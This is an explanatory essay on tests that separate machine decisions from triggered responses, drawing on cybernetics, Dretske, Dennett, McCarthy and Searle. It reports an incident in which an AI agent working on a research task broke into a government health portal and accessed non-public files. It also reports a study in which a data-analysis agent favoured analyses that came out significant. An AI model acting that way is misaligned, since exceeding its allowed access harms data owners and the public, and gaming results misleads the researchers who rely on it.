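# When does a machine choose? Tests that separate a decision from a triggered response

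## Four machines and the question they raise

A machine's output can be a triggered response or a decision. A trigger is a device that someone set up in advance to give a particular output whenever a simple condition holds. In the everyday sense, a system makes a decision when it selects among two or more possible actions in a way that relates to its goals. Engineers, philosophers and, more recently, AI safety researchers have proposed tests for telling the two apart. Some tests use only the machine's behaviour, while others need its history or require an experimenter to open it up or change its surroundings. Most of the hard cases are machine-learning systems, because nobody wrote down their behaviour line by line.

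### The cases

A tripwire connected to an explosive charge responds to one quantity, the tension in the wire. When the tension passes a threshold, a switch closes and the charge goes off. The person who laid the wire set the whole rule, and the device works the same way whether a deer or a soldier trips it.

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. The manufacturer built the switching rule, and the householder supplies one number, the set point. A typical model set to 20 °C turns the heater on at about 19.5 °C and off at about 20.5 °C, because a single switching temperature would make the heater switch on and off rapidly. Unlike the tripwire, the thermostat affects its own later measurements.

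Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A policy network for Go is a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a twelve-layer network on professional games until it predicted the expert's next move in 55% of positions. They then tested it against GnuGo, a conventional program that searches, meaning that it tries out sequences of moves to see where they lead. The network won 97% of games without any search.

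The strongest Go programs combine a neural network with search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero as having a network that outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning, and a separate search procedure that repeatedly consults the network about possible later positions. The machine considered here is the network alone, with its parameters frozen after training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates one such network, from the program KataGo, at the level of a weak professional without search, and as superhuman with search beyond 128 playouts (simulated continuations) per move. Engineers chose the network's layers, its training data and the method for adjusting its parameters, but they did not specify which move to play in each position.

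A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write code, and an agent booking a flight works the same way. A program called the harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a text called the context. The model extends this text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. When the new text names a tool, such as a web search, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it produces a final answer.

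Several parties contribute to the language agent's rule. One company trained the model, a developer wrote the standing instructions, and the user typed the task. Web pages and files that the agent reads while working also enter the context, so the people who wrote them have some influence on what it does next.

### Terms for describing them

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the system has observed and done so far. All four machines have a policy in this sense. The tripwire's policy is to fire with probability 1 if the tension exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not.

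A policy describes a machine from the outside. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, the complete mapping from histories to actions, from the agent program that produces it. In principle, one could write the function as a table. For chess, the table would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so any real chess machine has to compute its moves with a far smaller program. Different programs can also produce the same table. The tests disagree, among other things, on whether such a difference, invisible from outside, can mean that one machine chooses and the other only reacts.

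Internal state is whatever a machine carries over from one moment to the next that can affect its output. Russell and Norvig show what can go wrong without it, using a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner has a dirt sensor but no location sensor and no memory, so it can have only one fixed response to a clean square. If that response is "move left" and the cleaner starts in the left-hand square, it stays there forever. A cleaner that flips a coin between left and right reaches the other square in two steps on average, still without remembering anything.

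The coin makes that cleaner non-deterministic. A machine is deterministic if the same input and the same internal state always give the same output. A machine that outputs probabilities can still be deterministic. Suppose the Go network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. The surrounding program can always take the top move, so that the same position always leads to the same move, or it can draw a move at random in proportion to the probabilities. Searchless chess networks take the top move, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Language models draw each token at random from the predicted distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

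Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on some measure, and deployment is the network's use afterwards. Playing games does not change a frozen Go network's policy, so if the network always takes the top move, an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it indefinitely. A language model's parameters also stay fixed during deployment. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the harness stores notes and puts them back into the context. Within a single run, though, the context grows, and an agent that has just read an error message will often act differently than before.

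A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as the claim that the charge would not have gone off if nobody had touched the wire. Such claims about people are hard to check because nobody can rerun the past, but an experimenter can often reset a machine, change one thing and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues let a data-analysis agent settle on a statistical analysis, then reset it and replayed it on many subsamples of the data, since a single run could not show whether it would settle on the same analysis when the results looked less favourable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, the model GPT-6-Luna returned to its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis came out statistically significant, even though the agent had taken explicit steps to restrain its search.

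Applied to the four machines, the terms give this picture:

| Machine | What it carries over | When its rule stops changing | Same input and state, same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Whether it has already fired | When someone lays it | Yes |
| Thermostat | Whether the heater is on | At the factory, apart from the set point | Yes |
| Frozen Go network | Nothing | At the end of training | Yes, if the program takes the top move |
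| Language agent | The context and any stored notes | Parameters at the end of training; instructions can change with each task | Often not |

### Two uses of the word "agent"

In engineering, the word "agent" does not separate choosing from reacting. Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, list thermostats as agents alongside worms, airplanes and countries, and add that an agent "is judged solely by how it acts".

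Because the definition is so broad, Russell and Norvig sort agents by design, in order of increasing sophistication. The first type, the simple reflex agent, uses condition–action rules to respond to its current input alone. Their example is an automated taxi with the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake". Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give the thermostat as the standard case. (Strictly, a thermostat with two switching temperatures also stores whether the heater is on.) A model-based reflex agent adds internal state and some information about how the world changes. Such a taxi can compare the current video frame with the previous one and detect that two red lights have just come on together.

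A goal-based agent combines such a model with a description of the situations it should achieve, and works out the results of possible actions. Russell and Norvig regard this as fundamentally different from following condition–action rules, because the agent considers the future. The reflex taxi brakes when brake lights appear, whereas a goal-based taxi could in principle infer that the car ahead will slow down and that only braking will avoid hitting it. The goal-based taxi also needs only a new destination to drive somewhere else, while the reflex taxi needs new rules for when to turn.

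A utility-based agent gives each outcome a number, whereas goals only divide outcomes into good and bad. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In an example from Adlam and colleagues, an agent chooses between walking to campus and taking the bus. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet −10, so a walk in the rain scores −5 and a dry walk +5. With a 0.8 chance of rain, walking has an expected utility of (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and the agent takes the bus if its expected utility is higher. The learning agent is the highest level, though learning can be added to any of the other designs. A learning element changes the part that selects actions, using feedback from a critic that compares results with a fixed standard of performance.

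The Go network is hard to place on this ladder. It maps the current position straight to a move, as a simple reflex agent would, but it learned that mapping through long training, and "reflex" is an odd word for professional-level play. The language agent has internal state in its context, and its instructions include a plainly worded goal, but the loop alone doesn't show whether the model uses those words as a goal-based agent uses its goal.

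Russell and Norvig use "agent" as a tool of analysis and do not claim that the world divides into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Calling the thermostat an agent in this sense therefore leaves open whether it decides anything.

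Philosophers of action usually start from a much narrower notion. In the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things, but only the first intentionally. The standard theory of action adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states make the event reasonable from the agent's point of view, such as a desire to see and a belief that the switch will light the room.

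On the standard theory, a reflex is not an action, because the person's beliefs and desires did not produce it. Russell and Norvig list one such reflex, blinking at an approaching object, among the human condition–action rules. A movement can also fail to be an action even when a suitable mental state helped cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on the rope to rid himself of another man's weight, and who is so unnerved by this intention that his hand slips. The intention set off the slip much as a footstep sets off a tripwire, but the climber did not perform an action. Defenders of the theory have to explain what "in the right way" excludes, and the encyclopedia calls this the most serious and persistent problem they face.

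Whether any machine counts as an agent under the standard theory depends on what beliefs and desires are. Most of the theory's supporters require internal states that really represent the world, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we instead attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts as a belief anything in a system that represents how the world is, and as a desire anything that represents a state to be brought about or ranks several such states. It concludes that, on these definitions, there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents. A critic could ask whether a thermostat's dial, which represents a target temperature, would then also count as a desire.

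Adlam and colleagues fall between the two traditions. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They knowingly exclude the thermostat because they are interested in the kind of deliberation people engage in. They allow the process to be deterministic or partly random.

The narrow and wide notions do not lie on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues for "minimal agency", which requires no mental representation but does require an organism that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and maintains itself through metabolism. This definition includes bacteria but excludes artificial systems.

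### Why a supervisor needs an answer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task at the time. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

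How an engineer prevents a repeat depends on why the agent went for the files. If a particular page or instruction set off a fixed pattern of behaviour, the engineer needs to find and remove it, and rerunning the same input is a reasonable test of the repair. If the agent went for the files because they served the research task, that repair blocks only one route. The agent still has the task and may find another way in on the next run, so the engineer also has to consider everything else it could use to finish the job.

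Whoever has to answer to the Australian government faces a related difficulty. A person who lays a tripwire chooses what sets it off, and can defend or regret that choice. If no employee wrote a rule that led the agent into a government portal, it is less clear which choice to defend. It might be the choice of the agent's training, instructions or access. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to have had the control or knowledge that blame requires.

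## Feedback, and where the goal came from

When an AI agent breaks into a government portal, an investigator can ask what steered it there and how it became a machine that would do this. Philosophers and engineers developed versions of both questions using the thermostat as an example. A feedback test checks whether the effects of a machine's output feed back to correct that output. A history test examines how the machine came to connect a particular input with a particular output, and therefore where its goal came from.

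### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that scientists could study purpose by looking only at behaviour. They treated any object, living or not, as something with inputs and outputs, and ignored its inner workings. The proposal grew out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

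"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts behaviour in steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of the output, so a thrown stone's flight is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is not, because its makers designed it to have no goal. A clock is not purposeful either, since its orderly movement heads towards no final condition. The same is true of a gun, which may serve its owner's purposes but works just as well when someone fires it at random.

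The paper then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In negative feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal, called the margin of error, controls what it does next. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for any signal from the fly to alter the movement, so the paper classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But elsewhere it states that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two passages by suggesting that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act but continues to steer only some of them. Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

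The thermostat set to 20 °C controls the heater through a feedback loop. As the room cools with the heater off, a strip made of two metals bends because the metals shrink at different rates. At 19.5 °C the strip closes an electrical circuit and the heater starts. As the air warms, the strip bends back, and at 20.5 °C it breaks the circuit. The radiators are still hot, so the room may reach 20.7 °C before it begins to cool again. If someone opens a window while the heater is on, the air warms more slowly and the circuit stays closed for longer. The thermostat needs no window sensor because the open window affects the temperature, which is the only quantity it measures.

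The direction of the correction matters. If an electrician reversed the switch, so that the heater came on above 20.5 °C and went off below 19.5 °C, the same parts would drive the room's temperature further from the set point. Even a correctly wired loop can fail if it overcorrects. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots its moving target, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again and finally misses. They compare it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, and whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, a claim that physiologists could investigate.

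A tripwire has no such loop, because no result of the explosion can correct the closing of the switch. The charge goes off even if the soldier who tripped the wire has already jumped clear. In this respect the tripwire is more like the gun than the frog. The frog's strike also runs without correction, but the frog directs it at a particular fly, while the charge explodes wherever somebody buried it.

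The language agent passes the feedback test easily. When it runs a program and gets an error message, it uses that result to correct its next edit. The frozen Go network is a less clear case. It receives a new position after each exchange of moves, so its input reflects the effects of its earlier play. But that input doesn't include how far it is from winning, so whether anything like a margin of error controls its moves depends on what its parameters compute from the board.

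### Taylor's clock and the pursuing car

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a perfectly static object surrounded by moving ones would be behaving under their definition of behaviour. Nahas recounts two of Taylor's cases about purpose. In one, someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, which then tends towards a particular final condition. In the other, a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, so its hands have reached a definite correlation in time with an event. Under the 1943 definition of purpose, both machines have become purposeful.

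Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Any process that stops ends in some state, and if an observer may call that state the goal, the definition excludes very little.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they made a partial concession by adding a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which covers the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle. But they still held that an observer should recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical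 sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, steered the car.

The car is a more persuasive answer than the compass, because the man on the road has the same reason to expect the car to turn when he turns, whoever or whatever is steering. But the reply concerns only how to describe and predict the chase, not whether the purpose belongs to the car or to its builder. Nahas reports that the philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

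### Persistence and plasticity

The broken clock is a problem for the 1943 definition because a single final state is enough to satisfy it. Later accounts depend instead on what a system does across many cases, including what it would do in cases that never occur. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda names two marks of a goal-seeking system: persistence, the ability to reach a goal by keeping to a trajectory despite disturbances, and plasticity, the ability to reach it by changing the trajectory to compensate for them. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if it jumps right. More generally, if reaching the goal had required a different action, the system would have taken it.

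Taylor's clock fails the test of persistence because its hands stay at ten past twelve if someone moves them there. The weighted wheel does better, because it tends to stop in the same place whether it is spun hard or gently. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that a machine is choosing.

The thermostat has persistence, as the open window shows, but hardly any plasticity. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps the same circuit closed indefinitely, even if there is an unused second heater in the room. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, grants that we can describe a thermostat as "wanting" a warmer room and "thinking" that closing the switch will warm it. But a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so we can describe that mechanism instead of talking about goals. By contrast, *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that Fulda discusses, has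 several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. A language agent also shows some plasticity if it tries another search tool when the first is out of service.

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the thermostat's loop of goal, perception and action as a basic model for the behaviour of animals from lizards to humans. He adds flexible decision-making and the monitoring of one's own behaviour to this model. A thermostat lacks both, so it is not much of an agent, although it shares an agent's basic organisation.

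Decades before cybernetics, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whom Wiener knew at Harvard, had concluded that self-correction was not enough for purpose in the full sense. In Nahas's account, Perry saw only a regular give and take between a thermostat and its surroundings. The thermostat's response offsets the change in temperature, but he thought it meaningless to say that the response occurs in order to do so. Perry looked instead to animals that learn by trial and error. One tendency keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success, while the actions it tries change. An action that survives this process is a means to an end because the animal has selected it for its suitability. On this view, nobody can tell whether an action is a means by watching it once, because that depends partly on how the animal came to perform it.

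### Who wired the strip to the furnace

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave this appeal to the past its most detailed form. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he defines behaviour as a process in which something inside a system causes an outward change. A person's arm can rise because a friend lifts it, but the person has raised it only if the cause was internal. Likewise, the thermostat's behaviour is the process of turning the furnace on, while the furnace lighting is only an event.

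*The Nature of Consciousness* uses a thermostat to distinguish two causes of a process of this kind. The triggering cause explains why the process happens now, in this case because the temperature fell below a threshold. The structuring cause explains why the process takes the form it does. The thermostat's bending strip could have rung a bell or opened a skylight, but it turns on a furnace because somebody wired it to one.

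Dretske describes the general problem using an inner state C that indicates an outside condition F and causes a movement M. In the thermostat, C is the bend of the strip, F is the temperature of the room and M is the furnace turning on. For C to matter as a representation, the fact that it indicates F has to explain why it causes M. It isn't enough that C does both.

In the thermostat that fact does explain the wiring, but only by way of the manufacturer. Someone knew that the strip's bend indicates the temperature, wanted a device that would keep rooms warm, and connected the strip to the switch for that reason. The beliefs and desires in the explanation are the designer's, so Dretske gives the designer the credit for what the thermostat does. (An examiner who counted the designer as part of the system under test could reach a different verdict.)

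Dretske's 1999 paper *Machines, Plants and Animals* applies a similar standard to living things. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes its requirement for agency: "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske considers a plant that botanists say changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. He rejects the phrase because such plants would change colour whether or not they attracted any. Natural selection takes the manufacturer's place here. Ancestors that changed colour at a useful time left more offspring, which explains why plants with this wiring exist.

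Learning changes the explanation. Suppose a young bird eats a brightly patterned butterfly and gets sick. Something in its brain already responded to the pattern, but that response had no connection with avoiding food. After the bad meal, the response makes the bird turn away from similar butterflies. It acquired this role because it indicated something that had made this particular bird sick. If the butterfly had been harmless, the bird would still eat others like it. So what the bird's own inner state represents now helps explain what the bird does, without a designer who understood the connection.

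### A network with a training history

The Go network's inner states were connected to its moves by training, not by hand. A program takes a position from a professional game, compares the network's probabilities with the expert's move, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that move more probable. Suppose that part of the network becomes active when a group of stones is one move from capture (real networks are seldom organized so neatly). If that activity helps to predict the expert's reply, training strengthens its connection to the moves that rescue the group.

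In Dretske's notation, C comes to cause M in the network because C indicates F, and no engineer needs to know that C exists. In this respect the network resembles the bird more than the thermostat. The engineers did choose the score that training improves, but evolution likewise supplied the bird's aversion to being sick. If the network is disqualified because it didn't choose its standard of success, so is the bird.

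A network's training history also affects which goal we should attribute to it. Maddison and colleagues trained their network to match expert moves, so training kept the connections that helped it do so, whether or not those moves won games. Dretske's test therefore supports the goal of predicting experts more than the goal of winning. If a network learned from the results of its own games, the test would give more support to the goal of winning.

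This history still explains what the network does after its parameters are frozen, just as past experience explains why a bird that has stopped learning still avoids the butterfly. But the frozen network will keep rescuing the group even in positions where that loses the game, much as the plant keeps changing colour when no pollinators come.

The same distinction applies to the Medicare incident. If a page the agent had just read set off the break-in, that page was the triggering cause. The structuring cause would be the training and instructions that led the agent to respond to such a page by trying to get restricted files.

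### Can the past do any work now?

Critics of Dretske's approach doubt that history can explain present behaviour. If a random number generator happened to produce a parameter file identical to the trained Go network's, the two networks would play the same move in every position, although only one had been trained. Whatever causes their moves must be in the parameters they share, so the training history seems to add nothing to the explanation.

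In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) describes the general worry that if a state could have the same effects without its meaning, then its meaning seems to play no causal role. Lalor rejects the underlying assumption that a state's causal powers must depend only on its local physical structure, and criticizes even Dretske for implicitly conceding too much to those who accept it.

Dretske's own distinction gives him a simpler defence. The wiring closes the switch, and the factory only explains the wiring. Although the two files agree in every digit, the structure of the randomly generated network has a different explanation, an extraordinary coincidence. This defence works when the aim is to explain why a network is the way it is. It is less useful for predicting the next move, because the history is then only evidence about the parameters.

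The thermostat also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on a device's history. Its metal strip can do its job because it bends by a different amount at each temperature. A strip that warmed with the room but never bent would still be reliably affected by the temperature, but no manufacturer could use it in a thermostat. How the strip bends is a fact about its present structure, which an engineer could discover without knowing who made it.

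Bauer raises a different difficulty. A system can fail to reach a goal, so there has to be a standard for success, and it is unclear what that standard could be for natural selection. Some lineages die out and others survive, but a norm that they ought to survive seems to play no part in causing either result. Bauer quotes William James, who wrote that survival enters a purely physiological discussion only as an onlooker's hypothesis.

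Training has a stronger case than natural selection here because the score is part of the process. The training program computes the score and uses it to correct the parameters. This is the kind of negative feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, except that it adjusts the network's parameters instead of its moves. The correction stops once the parameters are frozen. Bauer lists "merely historical correction" among the marks of an ersatz norm, and a frozen network's training score seems to fit that description.

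### Goals that keep their owner in existence

Some philosophers of biology would reject both the thermostat and the Go network as agents, however well the thermostat corrects itself or the network has learned to play. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose "minimal agency" requires metabolism, belong to a tradition that bases goals on self-maintenance. Babcock and McShea (2024) summarise the underlying idea in *Agency as Internal Control*: the parts of a living thing fit together in a way that gives it a special causal power over itself. Fulda considers the goals of guided missiles and thermostats derivative because designers set them, whereas organisms determine their own.

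The account gives a physical meaning to "their own". In a cell, enzymes help make the materials of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. Theorists call this arrangement, where the parts produce and maintain one another, closure of constraints. In the version Fulda examines, agency is such a system's capacity to deal with its surroundings in ways that maintain this organisation. If a bacterium stops taking in food, it eventually falls apart. A thermostat in a freezing house comes to no harm, and only the people who live there have a reason to care about the temperature.

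Nahas argues, against the whole cybernetic approach, that a theorist can't explain purpose in general by starting from artefacts. An artefact has a purpose because somebody makes or uses it for something, so its purpose already presupposes an agent. This argument is strong on the question of whose purpose a torpedo serves, but weaker against the narrower claim that error correction explains how both torpedoes and cats stay on target.

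The boundary of self-maintenance is hard to draw. A flame persists by producing the heat that keeps it burning, and few people would call it an agent. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, though the norms governing their persistence have different origins. They conclude that persistence is too permissive a test. For the biological systems they study, they also require an internal organisation that adjusts the system's interactions with its environment in light of possible futures. But they treat internally grounded purpose as one diagnostic among several, and one that can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

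Self-maintenance also fits human action awkwardly. People collect stamps and prove theorems, which does nothing for their metabolism, and some knowingly die for a cause. A defender can say that only a self-maintaining being could have such goals, but then self-maintenance no longer identifies what the goals are. A robot that recharges its own battery raises the opposite problem, because it helps keep itself running but neither builds nor repairs its parts. The account needs a principled way to say how much self-maintenance is enough.

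Even if self-maintenance is the right test for having goals of one's own, a machine could fail it and still make decisions. A courier who delivers a parcel to an address someone else chose still decides which road to take.

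## Predicting a machine by its beliefs and goals

We can usually predict which road a courier will take if we know where the parcel has to go and which roads the courier believes are open. We don't need to know who chose the address or how the courier learned to drive. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this method into a test. In his view, a machine has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it does is a good way to predict its behaviour.

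### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, an observer works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. A cook does roughly this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and the observer then has to go back to the physical stance. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what serves its goals, given its beliefs.

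Suppose that someone playing against a chess program leaves a knight where the program can capture it. The knight is bait. If the program takes it, it will lose a rook, a more valuable piece, three moves later. To predict the program's move from the physical stance, an observer would have to calculate the currents in a computer chip. From the design stance, the observer would have to read the code and carry out by hand a search that might cover millions of positions. The intentional stance needs only four steps:

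1. Treat the program as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. It has the full position and looks several moves ahead, so it should believe that taking the knight will cost it the rook.
3. Work out what it ought to want. Its purpose is to win, so it should want to keep the rook more than it wants the knight.
4. Predict the action that serves those wants if the beliefs are true. The program will leave the knight alone.

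Dennett's basic rule for the second step is to attribute to the system belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false or missing belief needs a special explanation. If the observer learns that this program looks only two moves ahead, the observer must stop attributing the belief about the rook to it and predict a capture instead.

The intentional stance often doesn't single out one move, but it still rules out most of them. Dennett points out that a typical chess position offers very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones.

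He calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way an intentional system, and he holds that there is nothing more to being a true believer. A later version of the definition, quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?*, changes this to "usefully and voluminously". "Voluminously" rules out a single lucky prediction, and "usefully" rules out predictions that the observer could have made just as easily without the stance. The system's construction doesn't matter, since *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's summary of his position, includes any system that passes, "whatever its innards". Its history doesn't matter either, so a Go network produced by a random number generator would get the same verdict as an identical network that was trained.

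The Go network passes the test in most positions, since an opponent can expect it to defend groups worth defending. But when it rescues a group and loses the game as a result, an observer who assumes its goal is to win will predict the wrong move. The observer then has to attribute a different goal to the network or return to the design stance.

### Stones, lecterns and thermostats

An observer can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing the goals afterwards. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground and believes that straight down is the shortest way. This predicts that the stone will fall, which we already knew, but not when it will land. With physics, we can calculate that a 20-metre drop takes about two seconds. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which he describes as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting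 to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he chose the belief and the desire to fit what he already knew it would do.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a tripwire helps just as little in predicting what it will do. "It wants to hurt whoever comes past" is less accurate than "it fires when the tension passes a threshold", because a soldier who steps over the wire in plain view doesn't set it off.

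The thermostat is the marginal case. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Someone who doesn't know how thermostats work can use these to predict its behaviour quite well, but an engineer doesn't need them. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that the stance is justified when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and its physiology may show nothing that these have in common. A thermostat has only one mechanism, so there is nothing for the stance to unify.

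Dennett adds that even the belief "the room is too cold" is too much to attribute to a thermostat. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors and controls. He then imagines engineers giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating this building, and more natural to read its internal states as beliefs about the building. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins, so on his account the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an enormous one.

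### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended the claim that thermostats have beliefs in more detail. According to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Whether the statement is useful is a separate question, which depends on whether it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine.

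McCarthy writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and gives criteria for judging a whole set of such claims. The beliefs should change reasonably as new information arrives and be as consistent as possible, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better, so a stone should be given no beliefs.

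McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Unlike Dennett, he doesn't ascribe to it a belief about whether the heat is on. He concedes that nobody needs beliefs or goals to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and the three beliefs apply to all of them.

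He also describes a fault in his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, neither was wrong; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part for each of these three explanations.

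McCarthy calls a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He thinks such a claim has a definite meaning only within a simplified theory of the machine, in which we can change the intentions and hold everything else fixed. Used as a test to separate decisions from triggered responses, this definition is easy to satisfy. If we treat the thermostat's set point as its intention, its switching seems to be deliberate, because turning the dial changes when it switches.

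The philosopher John Searle thought this stretched the word "belief" too far. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three, and Searle professed to admire his courage.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that we say a door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". Intentionality here means being about something, as a belief about the weather is about the weather. A thermostat's state is about the temperature only because people use it to control the temperature. Searle holds that the machine has no understanding in the literal sense, not even partial understanding.

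Searle's main argument is a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The man does everything a computer following the same rules would do, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

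The explanation about tools fits the thermostat well but the Go network less well, because training gave the network internal states that no person has ever looked at or used. The Chinese room applies to both, since a clerk could calculate the network's moves on paper without learning to play Go. Still, Searle's conclusion is about what the machine understands, and an observer outside the room will predict its answers best by assuming they come from someone who reads Chinese. Dennett also denies that people's beliefs come to be about things in a fundamentally different way from a machine's. His belief that the boiler is on is about the one in his own cellar because he is connected to that boiler, and the thermostat's belief is about the boiler it is connected to for the same reason.

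### Whether the pattern is really there

If a system counts as an agent because the stance helps someone predict it, agency might seem to depend on who is making the prediction. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can calculate everything people will do, particle by particle. To them we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers, and they could predict us without attributing beliefs to us.

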